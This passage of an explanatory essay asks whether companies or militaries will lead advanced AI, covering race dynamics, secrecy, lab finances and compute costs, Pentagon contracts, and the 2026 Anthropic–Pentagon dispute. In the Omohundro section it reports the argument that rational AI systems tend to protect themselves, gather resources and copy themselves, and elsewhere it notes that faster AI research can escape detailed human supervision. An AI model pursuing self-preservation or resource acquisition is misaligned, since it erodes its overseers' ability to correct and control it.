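# Will corporate and military laboratories lead advanced AI, and what would that mean for safety?

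## The argument that companies and militaries will get there first

Universities, start-ups, large technology companies, volunteer software projects, military research agencies and intergovernmental bodies could all in principle build very advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep such systems from doing harm, have long suspected that profit-seeking companies and military-funded laboratories will get there first. They also expected these developers to keep their discoveries secret and to hurry. If these writers are right, part of the danger comes from who builds the technology and the pressure they are under, and developers may not use a sound safety method because they feel unable to wait for it.

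In most of these writings, the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary. Some authors require only that a machine pass the Turing test, in which people must mistake it for a human in a typed conversation. Shulman and Armstrong (2011), who compared a race for AI with the race for nuclear weapons, had in mind the much harder goal of programs able to replace people in almost every field, including AI research.

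Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Training one takes an enormous number of calculations to adjust the model's internal parameters, and the amount of calculation is called the training compute. Compute requires chips and electricity, so it affects who can afford to compete. A frontier laboratory is any organisation that trains frontier models, whatever its legal form.

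A corporate laboratory depends on investors or sales for its money. A military or intelligence body runs a defence-funded laboratory or pays for its research. A company that merely sells to the armed forces is a military supplier. A supplier decides what to study and can build for its whole market, then offer an army the result, while a defence-funded laboratory works on problems that a defence body wants solved. Safety investment is the money, staff, compute or time that a developer spends on making a model less likely to do harm. It includes holding back a release for another month of testing, even if that requires no extra money.

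### Four claims in a chain

The argument has four links:

1. Advanced AI is expensive to build, and it promises profit and military advantage.
2. Companies and defence bodies will therefore pay for it, and they will lead.
3. Both gain by withholding what they discover.
4. Each fears a rival's lead, and so each spends less on safety than all of them would prefer.

The argument relies on forecasts of what AI will cost, what it will earn or win, and who will lead. These may turn out wrong, and budgets, chip purchases and records of who trained which model are direct evidence about them. The argument also claims that developers gain by withholding their work and that fear of a rival holds down safety investment. These claims about incentives are harder to test, because a stronger incentive can outweigh a real one. A company that profits from hiding a method may still publish it if the researchers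 it wants to hire care about publishing.

The argument also holds that competition can lead even careful developers to neglect safety. Suppose two companies could each release a model six weeks sooner by skipping a round of tests. A company that skips them alone gets ahead, but if both skip them, neither gains on the other and both models are released without those tests. Both companies might gladly sign an agreement to run the tests, but neither wants to run them alone. Part of the harm would also fall on people outside both companies, which economists call an externality. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a formal model of this reasoning, in which more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger.

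Any of the four links can fail while others hold. If advanced AI turned out to be cheap, rich organisations would lose their natural advantage, but developers would still fear their rivals, and would have more of them. Developers who published everything could race just as hard. A secretive developer might take its time if it were so far ahead that nobody could catch it.

The forecast could also be half right, with companies leading and militaries behind. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, saw some AI expertise moving from military to commercial enterprises as the commercial market for autonomous vehicles and aircraft grew. It concluded that banning a military technology may achieve little when the commercial sector has something as good or better. Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) counted AGI projects around the world and found a similar shift. Between 2017 and 2020,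 the number of projects in private corporations rose, while the numbers of academic projects and projects with military connections fell.

That count is weak evidence, though, partly because the changes were small. The institute's first survey identified 45 projects in 2017, but the update found 70 that had been active that year, so the first survey had missed a large part of the field. A count also gives a handful of enthusiasts the same weight as a laboratory with hundreds of staff, so it can show which kinds of organisation are trying but not which are ahead.

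A corporate lead would not necessarily be bad. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more corporations could develop AGI, provided that investors from many countries can hold shares, the companies strengthen their governance, and a government sets the framework for responsible development. His proposal builds on the kind of organisation that older writers saw as a source of danger. Whether corporations will lead is therefore a separate question from whether their lead would be dangerous.

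### Omohundro's case from speed

*Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, a 2013 preprint by Steve Omohundro of the firm Self-Aware Systems, is an early statement of the pressures behind the argument. Its abstract begins, "Military and economic pressures are driving the rapid development of autonomous systems." The sentence is the same in the 2014 journal version. Omohundro calls a system autonomous if it pursues its goals by actions its designers did not plan in advance.

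In *Autonomous systems are imminent*, Omohundro (2013) argued that the need for fast reactions pushes companies and militaries towards autonomous systems. He observed that most systems at the time behaved in pre-programmed ways, and a person stepped in when something new had to happen. In high-frequency trading, where firms compete over milliseconds, a human decision comes too late to be useful. He thought the pressure was strongest in war, where the speed of a missile defence system such as Israel's Iron Dome can decide whether people live, and the side that detects and acts first in cyber conflict has the advantage. He cited a 2010 US Air Force report predicting that by 2030 humans would be the weakest link in a wide array of systems, and a 2011 Defense Department report that named full autonomy as the ultimate goal for ground vehicles.

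This is also why arms races shorten schedules. Once one side removes the human from the loop, a rival that keeps one is at a disadvantage in every fast exchange until it does the same. A side that waits to be sure its system is safe then risks falling behind as its rival progresses. Omohundro added a commercial motive that has little to do with reaction time. Software that runs a business without human help is cheap to copy. He mentioned a proposal for programs that would rent out storage space or server time, take payment in bitcoin and hire people online for whatever they could not do themselves. The owner of one such program can make a thousand copies, while a business that needs human staff grows only as fast as it can hire. He therefore expected automated "business arms races" that would speed up development further.

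Omohundro (2014) collected evidence of the money involved for a Stanford talk, *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*. His slides list Google's $500 million for the AI company DeepMind, Amazon's $775 million for the warehouse robot maker Kiva, and IBM's $1 billion for its Watson system. They also cite an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that automation and related technologies offered a $50 trillion opportunity by 2025, about half of it in knowledge work.

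All this is decent evidence of motive, since companies and armed forces wanted faster and more independent machines and were already paying for them. It is weaker evidence about who would build AGI. Warehouse robots and missile interceptors are narrow systems, and an organisation can buy many of them without getting any closer to a machine that does most intellectual work. Of the purchases on the slide, DeepMind is the most clearly relevant to general AI.

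Omohundro's argument also has a difficulty with cost, because it relied on hardware becoming cheap. He noted that an iPad 2 matched the fastest supercomputer of 1985, and he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's argument that hardware at the level of the human brain would be "cheap and plentiful" within a decade or so. He therefore expected very powerful autonomous systems within about the same time. But everybody can get cheap and plentiful hardware. If AGI needed nothing else, a small group could compete with Google, and the expense would give companies and militaries no particular advantage. His argument explains why they would want AGI, for profit and military advantage, but it doesn't show that any barrier would keep others out. Whether such a barrier exists depends largely on training compute.

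He also argued in his abstract that systems that choose their actions rationally will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, copy themselves and use what they have efficiently, whatever their goals. Such systems, he warned, will cause harm unless their designers take great care. He proposed starting with limited systems that designers can prove safe and reaching powerful ones in stages, with high confidence in safety at each stage. Developers in an arms race would have little time for this staged approach.

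### Governments, secrecy and a shared risk

Two years earlier, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, who was then at the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had made a different argument about the military. They worried less about battlefield robots than about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress speeds up enormously. A state slightly behind in drones can still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attacker. But a government might start an "AI Manhattan Project" to gain a few months or years of sole access to the technology behind an intelligence explosion. Rivals a few months behind could then find themselves many generations behind in technology, and the leader might be able to disarm them safely.

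Shulman and Armstrong used nuclear weapons as a rough guide to how long a lead can last. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the American project and Britain had formally taken part in it. Delays that long during an intelligence explosion could permanently settle the balance of power. Shulman and Armstrong acknowledged that this argument depends on the speed-up being large and on governments taking that possibility seriously enough to act on it. If either condition fails, a state has much less reason to build advanced AI itself.

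Their reasoning about safety is close to the fourth link above. An accident with advanced AI would threaten everyone, while the benefits would go to whoever got there first, so each competitor has reason to accept more risk than suits the group. In their example, more computing power speeds up research by letting AI systems run faster or in more copies, but people can then no longer supervise the work in detail. They added that the powers with the most optimistic or most cavalier view of the risk are more likely to take the lead, so the leader might be among the least careful even if most developers are careful.

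Shulman and Armstrong found little historical evidence of how much risk real governments would accept. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but their calculations made it look extremely improbable, so nobody had to decide whether a decisive weapon was worth a serious chance of killing everyone. The abstract dealt with states and did not mention companies. A reader commenting on the online version asked whether a corporate arms race deserved consideration as well, and suggested IBM as a candidate.

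Some defence specialists reject the phrase "arms race" altogether. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021)

One paper accepts that nations compete to adopt military AI but argues that this competition doesn't fit the traditional definition of an arms race. It still warns that the competition could make wars faster and more violent and leave people with less control over them. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI takes roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget, and described an "adoption competition" over which organisations can put the technology to use. That is still several billion dollars a year, but a military that is mostly trying to adopt AI looks more like a customer than the leader the argument predicts.

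These early writings treat secrecy partly as a safety problem. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* repeats a point from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), that competing teams could not share what they learn about controlling AI. If so, secrecy does harm even if no team cuts its safety budget, because each has to find the same solutions and repeat the same mistakes. The essay also considers secrecy towards governments. Private developers who feared a state takeover might work in secret or move to a country that would leave them alone, and according to the essay, hostility between countries would make such outcomes worse.

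### The other candidates

Not all specialists at the time assumed that companies or militaries would build AGI first. *How Long Till Human-Level AI* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of some of them at AGI-09, a conference on general AI in Washington, and *How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) gives the full assessment. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, one set of questions covered how likely harm would be if the first AGI came from an open-source project, the US military, or a private company focused on profit. The experts reached no consensus. These questions did not cover which of the three was most likely to build AGI first.

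Others favored an open-source community, whose members publish their code for anyone to inspect and change. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) doubted that any method could guarantee a friendly AGI, but they rejected the idea that humanity must either restrict the research or pursue it recklessly. Openness appeals because it lets many people search a design for errors and makes it harder for the designers to pursue their own interests in secret. For an open-source project to reach advanced AI first, developers would have to gain more from sharing their work than from withholding it.

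A university group or a small private team could build AGI first only if the cost of AI stayed low or a few deep ideas made up for having less money. Universities had done much of the research in AI from the start. Among the private efforts, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had proposed work on a design that its makers could prove was friendly to humans.

An international project would address the rivalry directly. Shulman and Armstrong thought that an agreement between states could be highly beneficial if it averted a race, allowed more rigorous safety measures and shared the gains among all the powers. They also recognised that it would be hard to police. AI research, as they saw it in 2011, needed only skilled people and computing hardware, not the rare materials and large, recognisable equipment that a nuclear programme needs. Inspectors would have to watch scientists and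 computers throughout every member state, and a government that cheated successfully might become too powerful to punish.

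## Why companies build the largest models

AI research still needs the skilled people and computing hardware that Shulman and Armstrong had in mind, but almost no organisation can now afford the hardware for a frontier model. Companies have an advantage over universities, which get a paper from training a good model, because a company can earn back part of the cost from customers and attract investors who expect it to find more customers.

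### How one model pays for the next

A company raises money from investors to buy or rent chips and to pay for the buildings and electricity needed to run them. With more chips, it can try more ideas and train a larger model. If that model is better, customers pay to use it, and the company uses that money to buy some of the chips for the next one. Rising sales also attract more investment, so the company can spend far more than it earns.

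Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose its accounts when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its figures are better evidence than most. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier.

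Much of this money goes back into computing. According to *The finances of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, more than half its revenue, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that computing is used to answer customers' requests, so Anthropic spends much less than this on developing new models.

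Investors then put more money into Anthropic than it had ever earned. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, the most on record, and chip and cloud companies including Nvidia, Google, AMD and TSMC put in most of a further $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic plans to spend part of the proceeds on compute, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) reported. It will probably spend some of the money with the chip and cloud companies that invested, because they make the chips or rent them out.

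The arrangement depends on continued growth. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion of this is due within twelve months, which Anthropic could pay from the $131.8 billion it held in cash and short-term investments even before the share sale. But the total equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending, and that the company could struggle if demand for its products has little room left to grow.

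OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, relies more heavily on investors. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), also citing an unnamed source, put its operating loss at $10.9 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that by the end of November its sales were running at about $50 billion a year, no higher than two months before. OpenAI had committed to spending about that much on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Compute alone would therefore use up everything its customers pay, so investors have to cover salaries and all other expenses.

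Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The revenue gap between the companies is therefore probably smaller than it looks.

The big technology firms spend even more. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) projected that the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, would make nearly $700 billion of AI capital investments in 2026. Some of that pays for data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. These firms can draw on older businesses, such as advertising and online retail, but even that income may no longer cover their spending. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta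 and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. By then, Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

### What it costs to train a frontier model

People usually quote the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. The most expensive run cost less than a million dollars a decade ago and costs hundreds of millions today, about ten times as much as when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. These estimates come from Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data in *The price of the frontier*. They are uncertain and include only the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up. A developer with a few hundred million dollars still has to find someone willing to rent it an enormous cluster of chips, or pay the full price of building one.

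In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that hardware made up 47 to 67 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model, research staff 29 to 49 per cent, and energy only 2 to 6 per cent. If costs kept growing at the same rate, the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

The cost of the final training run leaves out most of the computing that goes into a new model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final runs for models it released. The rest went on experiments, generating training data and other research. This estimate covers one company in one year, but it suggests that a laboratory may need to spend about ten times the cost of a model's final training run to develop it.

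The hardware also needs data centres. One that draws a gigawatt costs about $38 billion to build and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI. All the world's AI data centres could draw 29.6 gigawatts in 2025, about as much as New York state uses at its peak, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

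OpenAI's data centres have computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip made for AI, according to an Epoch AI estimate based on the electric power OpenAI says it has. Suppose a well-equipped university has 1,000 H100s. If OpenAI used a tenth of its computing power for a 90-day training run, the university would need roughly 170 times as long, or about 42 years, to do the same amount of calculation. A public research programme with 20,000 H100s would need a little over two years, if it did nothing else with them.

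The university, the programme and the 90-day run are hypothetical, and real ones would change the answer. But even with ten times as many chips, the university would still need four years. The public programme is a more serious candidate because a government could decide to buy it more chips. But it would still finish its run two years after OpenAI, with no computing power left over for the experiments developers use to decide what to train.

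### How OpenAI became a company

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It was still one two years later, when *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) listed it among the three largest AGI projects in the world. A nonprofit can take donations and charge for its work, but it can't sell shares, so it can't offer investors a large return.

In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" arm under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that was to go to the nonprofit. In 2025 OpenAI removed the cap and turned the arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and a stake in the company.

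The accounts for that year show why donations would not have been enough. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, explains that these numbers come from a leaked statement that the writer Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified. They are therefore less reliable than Anthropic's filing, but even an error of several billion dollars would leave a very large gap to cover. The Straits Times reported that by November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a public share sale until 2027.

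The first change came more than three years before ChatGPT, when OpenAI had very little to sell, so it is hard to explain as a response to existing profits. The need for capital explains it better, though not fully. OpenAI had to offer investors some return, but that alone didn't determine how high to cap the return or how much power the nonprofit should keep.

### Counting the builders

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's surveys of AGI projects recorded part of this shift towards companies. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found 72 active projects in 37 countries, against the 70 they now knew to have been active in 2017:

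| Where the project was based | Active in 2017 | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Private corporations | 32 | 39 |
| Academic institutions | 21 | 15 |
| Public corporations | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofits | 6 | 6 |
| Governments | 4 | 3 |
| No formal home | 4 | 7 |

Some projects fall under two types of institution, so the columns add up to slightly more than the 70 and 72 projects. For example, OpenAI counts as both a private corporation and a nonprofit in 2020.

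Only nine of the 72 projects had military connections, even though Fitzgerald and colleagues counted basic science grants from military research agencies when the armed forces had no particular use for the results. They found no government pursuing AGI as a major strategic project. These findings fit poorly with the old forecast about military laboratories, at least among projects that left public traces. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence that year, and Fitzgerald and colleagues estimated that a similar number might be hidden in 2020.

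The four largest projects in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic projects based in Lausanne, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. A project then counted as large if it had about fifty full-time staff, so a well-funded university group could still be among the biggest in the world. By September 2026, Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees, Financial Express reported.

Baum had already identified the condition that would favour companies, "AGI profit-R&D synergy", in which long-term research on AGI also makes money in the short term. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought the growth in corporate projects might be a sign of this synergy, but they also pointed out that interest in all kinds of AI had grown. The revenue figures for 2026 are much stronger evidence. Companies that say they are working towards AGI now sell the systems they develop along the way, so research that might have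 needed a donor willing to wait decades has customers within months.

The AI Index counts notable models, so it leaves out projects that haven't produced one. Using Epoch AI's database, it counts 95 for 2025. Companies made 87 of them, or 91.6 per cent, and companies and universities made five together. Academic institutions made one on their own, and two came from elsewhere. Stanford HAI, which publishes the index, credits OpenAI with 19 models, Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. Neither of the Lausanne brain projects is among the twenty organisations it lists for that year.

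How much this proves depends on what "notable" means. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can qualify in any of these ways:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost of over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance at the time on a recognised test
- historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

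Several of these rules favour companies. A model can qualify because it was expensive or popular, even if it contains no new idea. University models are more likely to qualify through citations, and hardly any 2025 paper could have collected 5,000 by February 2026, when the AI Index copied the data. The rules have also changed, since another Epoch AI page still sets the threshold at 1,000 citations. So "over 90 per cent" is a good estimate of companies' share of large and widely used models, but it probably exaggerates their share of the field's new ideas.

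The count also can't include secret systems, because Epoch AI requires reliable documentation that a model exists and learns about models from papers, company announcements and the news. A powerful model that an intelligence agency trained in secret would be missing from the database, as would one that a company kept for its own use. The published counts therefore can't rule out that a military laboratory is ahead.

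The limited supply of chips makes a large AI project harder to hide, though it doesn't rule out a secret one. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and a frontier project would need a great many of them. But Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a government could in principle assemble a large cluster from chips that are already outside the leading laboratories.

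### Could cheaper training let outsiders lead?

Omohundro expected very powerful AI partly because hardware was getting cheaper. Each calculation does now cost much less, but as Axios observed, developers have found uses for so many more calculations that total spending has risen.

Better methods can also replace hardware. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo achieves comparable results on several tests, and credits this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. This suggests that the large companies may be spending more than they need to.

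"Comparable" overstates OLMo 3's performance on at least one of the tests, though. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3 scored 78.1 per cent on AIME 2025, a set of hard mathematics problems, while the other models in the comparison scored between 91.3 and 95.7. Building a small model that comes close to a large one shows that an existing level of ability costs less to reach than people thought, but it doesn't show that the same budget would have been enough to get there first.

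The difference comes largely from the experiments. When nobody knows which design will work, a laboratory pays for the failures too. Once a leader has released a model, others know that its level of ability is possible and may learn something about how to reach it. Epoch AI argues that a competitor that learns what works from the leading laboratories could reproduce the results of OpenAI's 2024 spending for a fraction of the original cost. If it needed only the final training runs, it would spend $500 million where OpenAI spent $5 billion. In practice it would need some experiments of its own, so the saving would be smaller.

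This helps explain how other developers can stay close to the leaders. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also found that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, yet Chinese developers produced nearly a third of the notable models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025. The loop of revenue and investment is therefore not the only way to build a good model. But the best-known Chinese developers are companies too, and several of them, such as Alibaba and Baidu, can fund AI with income from their other businesses.

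A better method also helps the companies that have the most chips. If a university finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the computing and publishes it, OpenAI can use it as well. The university can then train a model as good as last year's, while OpenAI can put ten times as much effective computing into its next one. To take the lead, the university would have to keep the method secret or find one that gains little from more chips. Some writers on AGI have hoped for a deep idea of that second kind. The companies are betting hundreds of billions of dollars against it, though their spending doesn't show that it is impossible.

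They could also lose that bet if customers stop buying more each year. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 per cent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, after growing by more than 140 per cent the quarter before, and OpenAI fell short of its own projections. In August, Epoch AI judged from Anthropic's case that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier computing. If finance did run short, the laboratories that depend on investors' money would have to slow down first. Google and other companies with large profits from other businesses could continue for longer, and so could a government, which doesn't need its models to make money.

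## How military money and power reach the laboratories

A government that trains no frontier models can still influence the companies that do. It can fund research and choose the problems, or buy finished models and negotiate the terms of use. It can also use the law to force a company to supply something, or to punish one that refuses. Research grants give a military much influence only when they cover a large share of a laboratory's costs. A legal order costs the government almost nothing and can hurt even a company that doesn't need government money.

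### Paying for research

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded American AI research almost from the start. In the 1960s it funded much of the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and left researchers largely free to choose their own projects. Around 1970 Congress told the Pentagon to fund only research with a clear military purpose, and DARPA began asking for more specific results. In 1983 it started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence and faster computers. Its goals included a driverless army vehicle and an automated assistant for fighter pilots.

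Companies turned some of this research into civilian products. Engineers who had competed in DARPA's driverless car races of 2004 and 2005 later built self-driving cars for Google, and a DARPA project on software assistants led to Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. So people who expected military laboratories to lead had decades of precedent for that view.

Anthropic now spends as much on computing in about nine days as DARPA's Strategic Computing program spent in ten years, or in about a month after adjusting for inflation. DARPA can still support ideas that companies neglect, but grants of its usual size can't set the direction of a frontier laboratory.

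### Buying what companies have already built

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop "agentic" tools, in which a model plans and carries out several steps of a task. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reports that the head of the office described this as a use of "commercially available solutions". The contracts pay for some development, and *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes them as agreements to build military prototypes. But the companies had already trained the underlying models with money from investors and customers. The Pentagon was paying to adapt those models, which makes the companies suppliers rather than defence-funded laboratories.

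The contracts run for two years, so a company that received the full $200 million would earn $100 million a year. That is about 2 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's. At their sales rates in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $200 million in a little over a day and OpenAI in a little under two days. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, or $200 million every five hours.

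xAI is the exception. Bloomberg put its revenue at $107 million for the third quarter of 2025, so the Pentagon's $100 million a year could have added nearly a quarter to its sales. A small laboratory has much more reason than Google to give a military customer what it wants.

All these figures are upper limits, and the companies may have received much less. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, found only one Anthropic contract in the public database of federal spending, a State Department award of $18,960. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, about $3.1 billion a month for computing, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, and the Pentagon's maximum would cover two days of that bill.

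The Congressional Research Service reports that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google, on its classified systems. Anthropic, whose models had been on those systems first, was not among them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whichever company made it, because the leader changes from month to month. He told reporters that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

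Michael wrote the memo that the Pentagon used to justify excluding Anthropic, so his review of the replacements calls for some caution. One US official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took him 20 minutes at home with a Claude subscription he paid for himself. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents. The armed forces may be buying frontier models but using them less effectively than an ordinary subscriber can.

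### The dispute over Claude

Until early 2026 the Pentagon relied on Anthropic more than on any other frontier laboratory. Anthropic says that in 2024 it became the first AI company to put frontier models on classified government networks. From March 2025 it supplied national security agencies with Claude Gov, which had fewer restrictions than the commercial version. Agencies could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

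In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, a new platform for its staff, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the emails that followed between Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

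Michael and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier setting any limits beyond those in the law. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Michael later told the court that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions, but that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request one. This is the Pentagon's best practical objection, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company's approval.

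Joel Thayer appeals to democracy in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may refuse the government's business, but can't embed itself in military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations. His institute filed a brief for the government in one of the later lawsuits. His argument is stronger against a company that interferes after delivery than against one that states its limits beforehand, as Anthropic did.

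Some of the friction came from military operations. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) relayed reports that US forces had used Claude in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic had then asked the Pentagon about it. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

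Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened either to declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the government would have to call the same product a danger to national security to carry out the first and essential to national security to carry out the second.

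Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

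That last sentence put far more than a $200 million contract at risk. Google was both a Pentagon contractor and one of the cloud companies Anthropic depended on for computing. Read literally, Hegseth's order would have made Google choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Anthropic's other large suppliers would have faced much the same choice. The government could therefore endanger a frontier laboratory by pressuring the companies that rent it chips, even though the government provided little of the laboratory's revenue.

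Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They didn't reach an agreement, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

### Wanting the model and banning the company

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that the company at first gave it to only about 50 partners. Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies, and the California court record cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that in May government lawyers were still defending the supply chain risk designation, arguing that Anthropic might cut off service at any time, while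 other officials worked out how to adopt Mythos. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reviewed the designation in early June and kept it.

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, to the public. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

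The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts thought the department wanted to keep Mythos from the Chinese government, while others complained that nobody could see how it had reached or reversed its decision. The public record does not connect the export controls to the dispute over military use. The controls still show how much power a government has without buying or building anything, since one order took two of the world's most capable models off the market for 18 days.

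Anthropic's sales show little sign of financial harm from the dispute with the Pentagon. Its annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in mid-February to more than $47 billion in May. Claude became the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store the day after Trump's order, and some users deleted ChatGPT when OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported Anthropic's claim that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That claim is compatible with the revenue figures, because a company growing this fast can lose a great deal of business and still triple its sales.

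### Why two courts disagreed

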